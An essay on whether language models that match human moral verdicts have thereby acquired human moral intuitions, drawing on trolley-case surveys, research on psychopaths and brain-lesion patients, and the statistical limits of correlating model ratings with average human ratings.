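# Matching Human Moral Verdicts and Acquiring Human Moral Intuitions: What the Behaviour of Language Models Can Show

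## Giving people's verdict and having people's intuition

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are language models with further training. When a user describes a situation and asks whether somebody in it acted wrongly, the model usually answers, and its answer is often the one most people would give. Moral psychologists, who study how people come to judge acts right or wrong, have reason to care about this agreement. Unlike people, language models have no evolutionary history, so studying a model that had picked up a human moral intuition might help show where the human one comes from. But a model can agree with people in several ways, some of which involve no intuition.

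### Two trolley cases and two imagined models

The usual illustration is a pair of stories that the philosopher Matt Bedke also uses to open *Intuitionism in Ethics*. In the switch case, a runaway trolley is heading for five people who cannot get off the track. A bystander can turn a switch to send it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In the footbridge case, the bystander stands on a bridge over the track, next to a large man, and can stop the trolley only by pushing him in front of it. Either act kills one person and saves five, yet many people who would turn the switch would not push the man.

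Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, asked 70,000 volunteers on a website what the bystander should do in each case. On average across countries, 81% chose to sacrifice the one person in the switch case and 51% in the footbridge case. The sample leaned towards young, college-educated men, and younger people accept pushing more readily than older people do. The drop in approval between the two cases is more typically human here than a flat "no" to pushing.

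Two language models could both answer that turning the switch is permissible and that pushing the man is wrong. One, the memorising model, was trained on text that contained the trolley stories thousands of times, nearly always with these same verdicts, and it repeats the verdict that goes with each story. The other, the means-sensitive model, responds to whether somebody's death is the means of saving the others. This is true on the footbridge, where the man's body stops the trolley, but not at the switch, where the five would be just as safe if the side track were empty. We can't tell the models apart from these two answers, however many times we ask for them.

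Two further cases do help distinguish the models. In the first, the bystander pushes a heavy sack of cement off the footbridge instead of the man. The wording barely changes, but now nobody dies. The means-sensitive model has no reason to object, while the memorising model may well still call the push wrong. The second case keeps the moral feature and changes everything else. Smoke is seeping into a hospital ward through a vent and will kill five patients, and a porter can block the vent only with the body of a sixth, who will suffocate. The means-sensitive model calls the porter's act wrong, but the memorising model could give any answer because it has no familiar story to rely on.

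The means-sensitive model is only a rough account of what people do. Awad and colleagues point out that the footbridge case also differs from the switch case in that the bystander uses personal force on the victim. A force-sensitive model, which classified actions as wrong only if they involved shoving someone, would give the same pair of verdicts. The study therefore included a third story, the loop case. Here too the bystander turns the trolley onto a side track, but the body of the one worker on it stops the trolley before it can reach the five.

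| Case | Is the death a means? | Personal force? | People choosing the sacrifice, in Awad and colleagues | Means-sensitive model | Force-sensitive model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | No | No | 81% | Permissible | Permissible |
| Loop | Yes, though many people find it hard to say | No | 72% | Wrong | Permissible |
| Footbridge | Yes | Yes | 51% | Wrong | Wrong |

Acceptance falls by 9 points from switch to loop and by another 21 from loop to footbridge, so people seem to respond to both features. Neither imagined model reproduces this pattern. The order of the three cases was the same in all 42 countries, although the drop from loop to footbridge varied a good deal between countries.

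### What an intuition is, and what a machine could have of it

A verdict is the answer that a person or a model gives about a case, such as "wrong", "permissible" or a number on a scale. In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001), the psychologist Jonathan Haidt defined a moral intuition as the sudden appearance in consciousness of a moral judgement, together with a feeling of good or bad, without any awareness of having searched, weighed evidence or drawn a conclusion. Moral reasoning, by contrast, has steps, and the reasoner is conscious of at least some of them. Haidt's best-known example is a story about a brother and sister who sleep together once, in secret, with two forms of contraception and no ill effects. Most people who hear it say at once that the pair did wrong. They then look for reasons, mention inbreeding or emotional harm, remember that the story excludes both, and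 often end by saying that they just know it is wrong.

Philosophers tend to describe intuitions as seemings, states in which something appears to be true. A stick half in water looks bent even to somebody who knows it is straight, and pushing the man can similarly go on seeming wrong to somebody whose moral theory has persuaded them that it is right. An intuition is therefore not a belief. Bedke explains that it is also not a hunch, a guess or a merely familiar opinion. The exclusion of familiar opinions goes back to the philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who warned that familiarity can make current opinions falsely seem self-evident. The memorising model is an extreme case of this, since its answer rests on familiarity alone. The psychologists' definition is broader, because fast, automatic thinking also produces hunches and impulses in which nothing seems true.

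Both accounts centre on a conscious event, and there is no agreed way to check whether a language model has one. In a table contrasting intuition with reasoning, Haidt also says that any rule-following organism or machine could carry out reasoning, whereas the intuitive system depends on the brain and body that house it. Taken strictly, this means that a language model cannot have a moral intuition, whatever it answers. Yet the same table lists pattern matching and parallel distributed processing as features of the intuitive system, and both are fair descriptions of how a neural network works.

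A functional reading avoids the difficulty by keeping only the part of the idea that behaviour could bear on. On this reading, having a moral intuition means being disposed to judge a range of cases as a person with that intuition would, whether or not any experience accompanies the judgment. Philosophers have proposed something similar for people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuition* (2012) discusses an account, which it credits to Sosa, on which having an intuition is being disposed to believe a proposition merely because one understands it. The standard objection is that someone driving home through heavy traffic keeps all these dispositions but is having none of the intuitions. The objection is fair, and it shows that the functional reading leaves out the moment when something strikes a person as true. The reading also leaves out the flash of approval or disapproval that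 Haidt included in his definition. An intuition in this functional sense is less than what people have, but evidence can count for or against the claim that a model has one. How far behaviour could ever establish that claim is a separate question.

A disposition of this kind can be described by a sensitivity profile, the pattern of which features of a case change a respondent's verdict, in which direction and by how much. In the trolley cases, people's acceptance falls modestly on average when the death becomes a means, and falls more when the bystander also has to push. It presumably doesn't change when the trolley becomes a tram. The memorising model has only surface agreement with people, since it gives the human verdict on cases that somebody has tested, but for reasons that would not carry over to altered or new ones. Its sensitivity profile is wrong because its answer depends on whether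 the story contains a footbridge and hardly at all on whether anyone dies. A model can also fall between these extremes. For example, it might respond reliably to harm as a means in stories about vehicles but not in stories about hospitals.

### Learning from people and learning about them

A model could pass every test of this sort, matching people on new cases as well as famous ones, and still lack the intuition. In *Is morality a gadget?*, Cecilia Heyes (2019) uses a distinction from developmental psychology that helps describe how, between learning from other people and learning about them. A learner learns from others by acquiring a competence that resembles what they know and depends causally on their knowing it. When someone learns about others, the others are only the subject matter, and no competence passes to the learner.

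Her examples show the difference between learning about other people and learning from them. Children learn to recognise faces by their overall layout, which requires seeing a great many faces. The people they see don't need this skill themselves, so a child who saw only people who had lost it through brain injury would acquire it just as well. To learn to read aloud, however, a child has to hear the right sounds while looking at the right letters, and only somebody who can already read will supply those sounds. Listening to illiterate people talk would teach the child nothing about reading.

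Moral learning could involve learning about people or acquiring their norms, and Heyes uses bowing to one's elders as a test case. A child might work out who bows to whom by watching and guessing, which would be possible even if the adults bowed only to get what they wanted. The child would then be learning mostly about people. But the child might also notice that adults look pleased when it bows to the right person and uncomfortable when it does not. If they react this way because they accept the norm, then the norm itself has passed to the child without anyone meaning to teach it. Heyes says that norms can "leak" from the people who hold them through their emotional behaviour and involuntary choice of words.

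Heyes was writing about children but mentions words, so the distinction is easy to extend to a program that learns from text. Writing is full of leaked morality. Somebody who reports that a man "abandoned" his mother at the station, rather than "left" her there, judges him without stating a judgement. Writing also contains plenty of information about morality, in opinion polls, ethnographies, and papers reporting that 51% of respondents would push. A model could acquire the competence that leaks through the first kind of text, or it could become very good at stating the kind of fact found in the second.

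In the second case, the model would be an opinion predictor, which accurately represents what people would say about a situation without itself judging the situation that way. An anthropologist can similarly forecast which marriages a village will condemn while condemning none of them. An opinion predictor is much more capable than the memorising model, and the tests that expose surface agreement do not expose it. When asked about the porter and the vent, it answers "wrong" because that is what people would say. If its forecasts are good enough, its answers have the same sensitivity profile as people's. Any difference between it and a model with the intuition must appear elsewhere, for instance in what it does when nobody has asked for an opinion.

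### How a language model learns

Language models are usually trained in two stages. In the first, the model is given a huge quantity of text and repeatedly predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. Nobody marks any passage as morally right or wrong. *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (2022) says that the model learns probabilities from statistical patterns in how words are distributed. Gabe Dupre, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and (Large) Language Models* (2026), gives tens of trillions of tokens for recent models, against 2 to 7 million words a year for a child. This stage produces a base model, which continues text and does little else. Given a moral question, it may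 answer, or it may continue with five more questions, as if completing an exam paper. In the second stage, developers train the base model further, on examples of good replies and on people's ratings of which replies they prefer, until it follows instructions and behaves in ways that suit its users. The result is called a tuned model, and the familiar chatbots are of this kind.

The two stages matter because a model can get moral verdicts from either. A tuned model that condemns the push may have got the verdict from the text, or from raters who liked cautious answers. A base model has had no such raters, so its verdicts bear on what the text alone supplies. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) tests a method by which a base model labels moral cases itself, with no human labels to learn from. The method appears to work only for concepts already salient to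 the model.

### The natural-experiment argument

The question matters beyond software because it bears on an old dispute about where human morality comes from. Haidt and Joseph (2004) describe the two sides in *Intuitive ethics*. Empiricists hold that children learn their morality through general learning mechanisms, without a built-in moral faculty, and that cultures resemble one another because they face similar problems. Nativists hold that evolution has built knowledge about such things as harm, fairness and authority into the human mind, so that children develop it even if no adult teaches them. Haidt and Joseph defend a modified nativism, in which people are born ready to feel flashes of approval or disapproval at certain patterns of events, and cultures build their virtues on these. The trolley results belong to the same dispute, since Awad and colleagues take the constant order of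 the three cases as a reason to look to basic cognitive processes, rather than cultural norms, for an explanation.

It is hard to separate the effects of human genes and a human upbringing in children, because every child has both. A language model seems to have the upbringing, or at least the written part of it, without the genes. Researchers in neighbouring fields have already used models this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supplement describes a debate about grammar in which the success of language models serves as a "possibility proof" that a learner can extract the relevant features of language from data. *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* gave people and the model GPT-3 a written version of the false-belief task, in which a character leaves an object in one place, someone moves it unseen, and the participant has to say where the character will look. The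 aim was to test whether exposure to language alone could produce sensitivity to what others believe. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) extended the test to 41 models and found that such sensitivity can develop from text, though the effect was considerably larger in people and no model fully accounted for it.

In ethics, Yuhan Fu (2023), in *Do we have a unified moral faculty?*, argues from the performance of large language models that machines can engage in moral cognition, and counts this against the view that humans have a psychological mechanism reserved for morality. The natural-experiment argument is a close relative with a slightly different target, namely where particular intuitions come from. It uses "culture" in Heyes's sense, for information that passes between people through social interaction and not through DNA. It runs as follows:

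1. Language models did not evolve as humans did, and they begin their training without an evolved moral sense.
2. What they learn about right and wrong they learn from text that people wrote, and so from human culture.
3. Some language models have acquired a human moral intuition, for example the intuition against killing one person as a means of saving others.
4. Therefore that intuition can come from culture alone.

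On the functional reading, the third premise is about an intuition, so a matching verdict is not enough to make it true. Neither the memorising model nor an opinion predictor satisfies it. The opinion predictor has learned a great deal about people's moral judgements but has not acquired the competence that produces them.

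## People who give accepted verdicts without the usual response

Philosophers and psychologists studied the gap between moral verdicts and intuitions in people long before machines could answer moral questions. They considered people who use moral words without meaning them, convicted psychopaths, patients with damage to one part of the brain, and people who take their moral opinions from others. Researchers had independent evidence that the psychopaths and the patients had blunted emotional responses, but still found it hard to design a test that revealed this in their verdicts.

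### Moral words in inverted commas

In *The Language of Morals* (1952), the philosopher R. M. Hare described a way of using moral words without making a moral judgement. A speaker can say that somebody ought to do something and mean only that the act meets a standard other people accept. In writing, the speaker could put the moral word in inverted commas. An opinion predictor always uses words like "wrong" in this way. Suppose a lodger in a strictly religious village tells a visitor that it is wrong to hang out washing on a Sunday. If this is only a warning about the neighbours, the lodger has reported local opinion correctly and can hang out washing when they are away without inconsistency.

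Hare could separate the two uses because he thought that a genuine moral judgement commits the speaker to acting on it. Someone who sincerely judges that they ought to visit their mother also accepts, on this view, the instruction to visit her. Many philosophers disagree, since a severely depressed person might sincerely make the same judgement and have no motivation to go. If they are right, a lack of motivation doesn't prove that a speaker is using "ought" in the inverted-commas sense. The wording doesn't prove it either, because the sentence is the same in both uses.

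### Rules that an authority could lift

Psychopathy looked like a chance to study real people who might give accepted moral verdicts without the usual response. This personality disorder involves callousness, manipulation, a lack of guilt and empathy, and impulsive antisocial behaviour. Clinicians usually assess it in prisoners with the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, scoring 20 traits from 0 to 2 after a long interview and a review of the prisoner's file. Psychopaths can generally say what the law forbids, but it was unclear whether they take "wrong" to mean anything more than "against the rules".

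The moral/conventional task, which psychologists first used with children, seemed able to answer this question. The experimenter describes a misdeed and asks whether it would still be wrong if somebody in authority allowed it. Children as young as three say that talking in class is fine if the teacher permits it, but that hitting another child is still wrong. In *A cognitive developmental approach to morality*, James Blair (1995) gave the task to ten psychopaths and ten other offenders. The psychopaths failed to separate the two kinds of rule, tending to say that every misdeed would be wrong even if somebody in authority allowed it. Blair had expected the opposite error, that they would treat hitting like talking in class, as something a teacher could permit.

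Blair's explanation was that the men were locked up and wanted to look reformed. Levy (2013), in *Psychopaths and blame*, points out that the same answers could mean that psychopaths regard all rules as moral. Another problem with the task is that immunity to permission can't be what makes a rule moral, since boxers can waive the rule against punching them and that rule is plainly a moral one.

Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, tried to remove the incentive to look good. They gave 109 offenders a list of misdeeds and told them that half were wrong regardless of the rules, so that the offenders could not simply condemn everything. Total psychopathy score did not predict how well the offenders sorted the list, although IQ and some components of psychopathy did. They concluded that there was too little evidence to say that psychopaths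 cannot know what is morally wrong.

But the new format may have changed what the task measured. Suppose the list has eight acts, and one prisoner thinks all eight are merely against the rules. If the experimenter asks about each act separately, he has to say so or lie. If he is told that exactly four are wrong whatever the rules say, he can just pick the four that other people find most shocking. Levy argues that the offenders were in effect predicting what most people think, which requires knowing how others use moral language but not having any moral beliefs. He adds that intelligence accounted for 54% of the variation in performance, as one would expect if the offenders were working out a pattern in other people's usage. Those who scored high on the emotional component of psychopathy did worse, and he suggests this is because they had to rely on their own judgement when the pattern didn't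 settle the answer.

Levy's argument doesn't depend on Hare's link between judgement and motivation. He thinks psychopaths may not believe some of the moral claims they make, and he predicts that they would say so if they were asked the right questions and had nothing to gain from making a good impression. This is a guess about an experiment that nobody had run when he wrote. The trade-off he identified is real, though, because the open format let the prisoners pose and the closed one gave away part of the answer.

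A more direct method is to ask some people for their own moral views and others for society's. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes an online study that did this with members of the public who varied in psychopathic traits. If people high in these traits know society's views and merely disagree, they should differ from other people only when giving their own. This was roughly true of the general preference for doing nothing over acting. The study also measured how much people's answers depended on whether a moral norm forbade or required the act. On this measure, people high in psychopathic traits seemed to differ both in their own standards and in what they thought society's were, and they were not especially good at predicting society's views.

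### Ordinary answers to dilemmas

In *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010) used trolley-style dilemmas, which involve no rule that an authority could lift. They tested 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 men with no convictions in the Netherlands. Each man read 21 dilemmas and answered yes or no to "Would you do this?" The harm was personal in 14 dilemmas, as in the footbridge case, and impersonal in seven, as in the switch case. All three groups said yes more often to impersonal harm, and their overall rates of agreement did not differ significantly. Levels of the stress hormone cortisol had risen significantly during a stressful task in the other two groups, but not in the psychopaths. The researchers concluded that people don't need normal social emotion to judge such cases, and that psychopaths understand right and wrong but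 don't care.

The conclusion is stronger than the data. In eight of the 11 dilemmas where personal harm would benefit other people, the psychopaths said yes more often on average than the comparison groups, and in four of them the gap was between 20 and 40 points. These gaps were not statistically significant, but a study with only 14 psychopaths and a lot of variation within each group could easily miss a real difference. The men were also asked what they would do, which is not quite the same as what they think is right. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* reports that, among 102 students, psychopathic traits were related to answers to "Would you...?" but not to "Is it acceptable...?". To check for lying, Cima and colleagues gave the men a questionnaire on matters such as the importance of keeping promises, and again found no difference between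 groups, but anyone who knows the accepted rules could fill that in correctly.

Standard dilemmas have a further weakness as a measure of moral sense. Somebody who would push the man off the footbridge may care a great deal about the five or very little about the rule against killing, and the answer doesn't show which. The experiments in *Beyond Trolleyology* separate these influences by varying whether a norm forbids or requires the act and whether its benefits exceed its costs. When the reviewers pooled the results, psychopathic traits had a correlation of −0.45 with sensitivity to norms and −0.15 with sensitivity to consequences, on a scale where 0 means no relation and −1 a perfect inverse one. On these figures, people high in psychopathy are much less responsive to norms and, if anything, slightly less concerned with the greater good, although they had often looked more concerned with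 it than others. *Rational, emotional, or both?* also found that the components of psychopathy can have opposite effects, so a total score may show no effect because they cancel out.

### Where a difference appeared

Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012), in *Psychopathy Increases Perceived Moral Permissibility of Accidents*, chose accidents as a case where knowledge of the rules and a response to suffering would lead to different judgments. In one of their 48 stories, Grace puts white powder from a container marked "sugar" into her friend's coffee. The powder is poison, and the friend dies. Most people rate what Grace did as somewhat wrong because her friend died, even though she meant no harm. In other versions she believes the powder is poison, or it really is sugar, or both. Twenty psychopathic inmates and 25 non-psychopathic ones each read one version of every story and rated the act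 from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (acceptable).

| What happened | Psychopathic inmates | Other inmates |
|---|---|---|
| Harm intended and done | 1.37 | 1.40 |
| Harm intended but not done | 2.40 | 2.41 |
| Harm done by accident | 4.63 | 3.84 |
| No harm intended or done | 6.17 | 6.02 |

The groups gave nearly identical ratings except for accidents, which the psychopaths judged more leniently in 37 of the 48 stories. Young and colleagues think that ordinary people feel a conflict here between the innocent intention and the terrible outcome, and that psychopaths feel less of it because the victim's suffering affects them less. The evidence is modest. The difference between the two groups of inmates only just reached the usual threshold for significance, and the link between psychopathy score and leniency was weak across all 64 inmates tested. The psychopaths' answer isn't obviously a mistake, since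 plenty of moral philosophers would say that Grace did nothing wrong. But it differs from the usual human answer, and the outcome affects their ratings less than it affects other people's.

*Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* offers a general reason why earlier studies missed such differences. Standard dilemmas test abstract principles, which people can apply by knowing what words and rules mean. When the researchers asked members of the public about acts that frighten others, participants high in psychopathic traits did judge differently.

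Brain injury is a clearer case of verdicts changing. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the front of the brain, is necessary for normal social emotions such as guilt and compassion. *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (Koenigs, Young and colleagues, 2007) reports a study of six adults with damage to this region on both sides. Their families and clinicians described severely reduced empathy, embarrassment or guilt in all six, and all six had weak skin responses to disturbing pictures. Their general intelligence and knowledge of social norms were largely intact. The researchers compared their responses to 50 written scenarios with those of 12 people who had damage elsewhere in the brain and 12 healthy people.

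The patients answered like everyone else on scenarios with no moral content, on scenarios with impersonal harm, and on eight of the 21 personal scenarios. In one of those eight, a parent abandons a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it, and every patient rejected the act. The patients differed on the other 13, where serious harm to one person would help many, as when somebody smothers a baby to save a group of people. On these, their odds of endorsing the act were 4.7 times those of the healthy group and 5.4 times those of the other brain-damaged group, and they endorsed it more often in all 13.

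Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients were relying on explicit norms, one against harming people and another in favour of helping as many as possible. Neither norm supports abandoning the baby, so knowing the norms is enough to reach the normal verdict. When the norms conflict, other people's strong aversion to the harm helps them decide, but the patients lack that aversion. Cima and colleagues prefer a weaker reading, in which emotion only makes a harm seem worse and some other process produces the judgement that it is wrong. On either reading, the loss of a response changed the verdicts in some cases but not in others.

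People with blunted emotions don't all show the same pattern. According to *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*, patients with this injury also tend to judge attempted and accidental harm by the outcome and neglect what the person intended. In contrast, the psychopaths in the coffee study gave the outcome of an accident less weight than other inmates did. A lack of normal emotion alone is therefore a risky basis for predicting which verdicts a person, let alone a machine, will get wrong.

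### Taking somebody's word for it

A person can also hold an accepted moral view sincerely without seeing for themselves why it is true. Alison Hills's *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009) gives the example of Eleanor, who enjoys meat but has begun to realise that eating it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking them through, she asks a friend she knows to be reliable. The friend tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. Philosophers call this moral deference. Unlike the lodger in the village, Eleanor really thinks that eating meat is wrong, and she may well give it up.

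Hills allows that Eleanor may know that eating meat is wrong, but denies that she understands why. Understanding, for Hills, requires a grasp of the reasons that make the verdict true, and this involves six abilities:

- following somebody else's explanation of the verdict
- explaining it in one's own words
- reaching the verdict from the reasons for it
- reaching the right verdict in a similar case from the reasons that apply there
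- identifying the reasons when given the verdict
- doing the same for a similar case

The abilities come in degrees, and nobody has to exercise them perfectly. Eleanor could repeat an explanation if her friend had given her one. But she would be stuck, as would the memorising model, if someone asked whether it is also wrong to eat oysters, which may feel nothing, or a deer killed by a car.

In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* (2017), Paulina Sliwa objects that Hills's account is too narrow. She takes moral understanding to be the ability to know right from wrong, and argues that Hills cannot explain why first-hand experience matters to it. Someone who has been publicly humiliated may come to see what is wrong with humiliating people, even if they could have listed the same reasons beforehand.

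The people who condemned the brother and sister in Haidt's story could not explain their verdict, so they would fail the second of Hills's requirements, yet their verdict is the textbook example of a moral intuition. Explaining a verdict is therefore a poor test for intuition, and a worse one for a language model, which has been trained on many explanations that people wrote. Of the six abilities Hills lists, judging similar cases is the best test.

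### Testing a model as researchers tested people

A test for a language model could start with cases where knowing the rules is not enough. If Koenigs and colleagues had used only the eight easy personal scenarios, their patients would have agreed with healthy people almost perfectly. Averaging over many cases can also hide a difference. Across the four rows of ratings in the coffee study, the psychopaths' figures and the other inmates' correlate at 0.99, and the overall averages differ by less than a quarter of a point. The gap of 0.79 on accidents appears only when accidents are considered separately.

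The wording of the question also needs care. A tester who asks a model which of two acts is immoral reveals that one of them is, much as Aharoni and colleagues did with their list. An open question brings back Blair's problem, because a tuned model may condemn too much if its raters liked cautious answers. It helps to ask separately for the model's own verdict, for most people's and for what the model would do, although a model can give the same answer to all three for different reasons.

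These groups of people differ from models in ways that limit the comparison. The psychopaths and the patients all have human brains and had human upbringings. The patients were injured as adults, after decades of normal emotion in which to learn what other people find wrong, and their ordinary verdicts may be left over from that time. Their verdicts therefore can't show that someone could learn to give them from text alone. Also, on the functional reading of intuition, the human cases are relevant to a model only to the extent that a missing response distorts the sensitivity profile.

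Researchers could also use skin responses, stress hormones and relatives' reports to establish, independently of the verdicts, that the usual response was missing. They then asked whether the verdicts had changed. A behavioural tester of a language model has to infer what produced the answers from the answers themselves, and has no agreed measure of the response. And a prisoner in Wisconsin has probably never read a paper on moral dilemmas, while a language model may have been trained on hundreds, including their scenarios and average ratings. Ordinary verdicts are therefore weaker evidence of an intuition when they come from a model than from a prisoner.

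## Agreement with average human ratings

Most research on the morality of language models has nevertheless started by checking whether their verdicts match people's. *Can AI language models replace human participants?* (Dillion, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) reported the result that began the discussion. It used 464 short scenarios that people had already rated for five published papers. The acts ranged from yelling at a server or stealing a parking space to rescuing somebody from an oncoming car. GPT-3.5, a model from OpenAI, rated each scenario from −4 (very immoral) to 4 (very moral). Its ratings correlated at .95 with the average human ratings, where 1 is the highest possible correlation.

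The researchers, who had expected the model to do badly, first gave it 16 other scenarios as examples. They also tested whether it had memorised the items. According to *How are those AI participants doing anyway?*, a forum post on the method, they gave the model only the beginning of an item and looked at how it completed it. This test can catch word-for-word copying, but a model that has never seen a particular sentence about yelling at a server may still have read many times that people shouldn't be rude to waiters.

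Kurt Gray, one of the researchers, wondered in Axios' *Social scientists look to AI models to study human behavior* (2023) whether studies still need human participants if GPT gives the same answers. The paper was more cautious, calling the finding a single anecdote, making no strong claim that models judge as people do, and suggesting that researchers use them mainly to try out ideas and draft questions. It also offered a simple explanation for the agreement. Moral ratings depend heavily on whether somebody acted on purpose, caused damage and had a vulnerable victim, and these features may be easy for a model to detect. Agreement was worse where intuitions compete. People condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team, but GPT-3.5 did not, and it rated killing enemies in war more harshly than people did.

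Some readers drew conclusions that a correlation can't support. The Canberra Times' *Using AI to shape public policy* reported a correlation of over .93 and concluded that human and AI evaluations were "almost identical".

### What a correlation leaves out

The correlation between two sets of ratings is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. Covariance measures how far the two sets rise and fall together, and standard deviation measures how spread out each set is. Dividing by the standard deviations removes all information about scale, so a model that halved every average human rating, giving −2 to a murder that people rated −4 on average, would still have a correlation of 1 with the human averages.

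A second weakness is that a few large differences between items can outweigh all the small ones. Suppose half the acts on a list are good, with human averages scattered around +3, and half are bad, with averages scattered around −3. The standard deviation within each half is 0.7. A rater who can tell good from bad, but not how good or how bad, answers +3 to every good act and −3 to every bad one. The variance of the human averages is 3² + 0.7² = 9.49, so their standard deviation is about 3.08. The rater's standard deviation is 3, and the covariance is 3 × 3 = 9. The correlation is therefore 9 ÷ (3 × 3.08), or about .97.

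This correlation is higher than GPT-3.5's .95, even though the rater scores stealing a parking space as being as bad as murder. Adding neutral acts hardly helps, because a rater who only distinguishes good, neutral and bad acts still reaches .96 if a third of the averages cluster around zero.

An ordinary person would do worse. *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (Dillion, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that individual ratings of a scenario had a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. If a person's ratings vary randomly around the average by that much, the raters compare as follows on the imaginary list, where the typical error is the square root of the mean squared error.

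| Rater | Correlation, whole list | Typical error, in points | Correlation, bad acts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers +3 or −3 | .97 | 0.7 | None, since every answer is the same |
| Answers +1 or −1 | .97 | 2.1 | None, since every answer is the same |
| Halves every human average | 1.00 | 1.5 | 1.00 |
| Typical individual person | .92 | 1.3 | .47 |

The first rater is closer to the average than the person on both of the usual measures, even though only the person has a sense of how bad different acts are. Averaging cancels out individual quirks, so a rater with no quirks can get close to the average without that sense. We can see this difference between the two raters only when we look at the bad acts by themselves.

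GPT-3.5 may well have done more than sort acts into good and bad, but how much more it needed to do to match human ratings depends on the items. Mickelberg and colleagues' *Impression formation stimuli* (2022), one of the five sources, used 160 statements about behaviour meant to range from morally positive to morally negative, with some near neutral. On items like these, sorting alone would produce much of the agreement with human ratings. It would help little with another of the sources, which consists almost entirely of violations. A single correlation over the whole collection doesn't show how well the model judged which violations were worse than others.

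### Gaps behind high correlations

Matthew Grizzard and colleagues measured the size of the differences directly in an experiment summarised in Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026). They had 940 people rate 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations, and had the version of GPT-3.5 from the 2023 study and the newer GPT-4o predict the average ratings. The correlations were again high, but the predictions clearly differed from the human averages in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to predict ratings that were too high for good and neutral acts and too low for bad ones. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* found a similar exaggeration in GPT-4's choices about whom a driverless car should spare.

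The models also used few distinct scores. Across the 60 situations, one model used nine and the other used 16, while the human averages took 57 distinct values. This comparison is a little unfair, because a single answer is usually a round number, while an average over hundreds of people rarely is. But rounding can't explain why the models, like the rater with no sense of degree, gave the same score to situations that people rated very differently.

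Newer models match average human ratings more closely. In the 2026 study by Dillion and colleagues, 727 Americans rated 144 scenarios, half from the 2023 collection and half rewritten versions of these. The models' correlations with the average ratings ranged from .93 for GPT-3.5 to .97 for GPT-5. But which model is most like people depends on the measure. Qwen-3-32B, a much smaller Chinese model, had the smallest typical error, at about 0.75 points, compared with 1.0 for GPT-5 and 1.4 for GPT-3.5. All of these errors are larger than the difference between two random halves of the human sample, whose averages differed by only 0.23 points per scenario.

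The researchers also report that GPT-5 and Qwen rated acts neither too high nor too low on average, and suggest that newer models may no longer have the faults Grizzard's team found. This test can't show whether this is true, because a model that rates good acts a point too high and bad acts a point too low can have an average error of zero.

Errors can also depend on what the scenario is about. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, gave 21 models a set of 116 vignettes that the 2023 collection had also drawn on. The set is based on moral foundations theory, developed by Haidt and others, which sorts moral intuitions into concerns such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. In a care vignette, a teenager chuckles at an amputee on the subway. In a loyalty vignette, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company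 did last year. The models rated how wrong each act was from 0 to 4, and Kirgis compared their ratings with those of a nationally representative sample of Americans.

The models ranked the types of violation in roughly the same order as people did. On average, though, they judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity more leniently. The largest gap was on loyalty, which suggests that the 2023 finding about disloyal coaches was not an isolated case. For almost every developer, the larger and more capable models were further from the human average than the smaller ones.

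This is compatible with the 2026 finding that newer models agree with people better, because a model can get better at ordering a mixed list of good and bad deeds while giving less and less weight to disloyalty. Kirgis's evidence for the trend is also fairly weak. He inferred it from a chart that reduces each model's scores to two dimensions, he had one human sample, and he calls the results preliminary. He suspects that the later stages of training are responsible, perhaps because loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which developers reward, but he can't confirm this with his data.

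Even if the trend away from the average is real, the models need not be losing human intuitions. They lean towards care and fairness, as American liberals do, and liberals have human moral intuitions too. A model can differ from the average because its sensitivity profile is unusual but still human, and a model that follows a crude rule can come close to the average.

### One average and many people

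People disagree about many acts, and an average rating doesn't show how much. Dillion and colleagues warned in their 2023 paper that a model can stand in for only one participant, since it tends to give a single typical answer instead of the range of human opinion. The 2026 study tested this by having each model rate the same scenario 500 times. Repeated rating was consistently one of the worst ways to reproduce the spread of human ratings. Asking the model to estimate the spread, or the share of people who would choose each number, generally worked much better.

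The narrow spread is a serious defect for somebody who wants to replace a survey. It matters less to whether a model has an intuition, because one person asked the same question 500 times would also give much the same answer each time. The success of the direct question is more revealing, because a model that can estimate how many people would choose −2 has information about people's judgements, which is what an opinion predictor has.

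The study also had Llama 3.3, a model from Meta, predict how 16,000 people in 32 countries had answered 36 survey questions on family and gender roles, given each person's age, sex, country, education, employment, religion and type of home area. Its predictions correlated at only .28 with people's actual answers. When it predicted the average answer in each country, the correlation was .50, and GPT-4.1 reached .60. These figures are far below .95, partly because people disagree more about family values than about whether it is wrong to steal a parking space. It is also unclear whether a human given the same seven facts would do much better at predicting a person's answers.

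The quality of predictions also varies between societies. *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which models overestimated the moral concerns of Western nations and underestimated those of non-Western ones. Prediction can work very well in the United States. Bickley, an academic at Queensland University of Technology, describes a 2026 study by Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues in which GPT-4's forecasts correlated strongly with the results of 70 American social science experiments with almost 120,000 participants. Bickley points out that a system can predict how people respond without understanding their behaviour.

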